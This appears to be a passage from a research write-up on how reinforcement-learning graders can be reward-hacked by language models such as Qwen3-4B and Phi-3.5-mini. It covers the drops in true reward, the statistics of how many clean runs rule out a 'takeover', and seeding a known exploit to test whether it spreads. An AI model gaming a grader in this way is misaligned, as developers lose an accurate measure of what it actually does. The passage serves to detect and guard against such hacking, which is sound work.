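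In two 150-step runs with Qwen3-4B, this grader lowered the true reward from 0.73 to 0.67 and 0.64, while an exact grader raised it to 0.84 and 0.91. With Phi-3.5-mini, which started at 0.67, this grader did no clear harm, even after 300 steps. When more supervised fine-tuning raised Phi-3.5-mini's starting score to 0.76, the same grader left it 0.09 below a model trained with exact rewards. A developer who had tested only the weaker starting model would have approved the grader. But the number of cited features increased in every run with this grader, so a developer could have used that count as a warning even where the damage was too small to detect.

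The number of steps can overstate how much training took place. Another grader rewarded only the correct decision, which Qwen3-4B almost always gave. The rollouts in a group therefore tended to get the same reward, and only 13 of the 150 steps provided a learning signal.

A clean run shows that one recipe, from one initialization, didn't produce visible hacking within that many steps. Repeating the run helps rule out luck, but it can take many runs. Suppose a stricter grader would reduce the true reward by 5% and a takeover would reduce it by 80%. The stricter grader is then worthwhile if the chance of a takeover exceeds 6.25%. Ten clean runs are compatible with a chance as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 47 clean runs to bring that upper bound below 6.25%. None of these runs would show what happens in longer training or from another initialization.

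A developer can learn more from a short test by first fine-tuning a copy of the policy to use a known exploit in, say, 10% of rollouts. If further training raises that rate, the grader rewards the exploit strongly enough for it to spread once the policy has found it. The developer still learns nothing about exploits they haven't thought of, or about how long the original policy would take to find this one.
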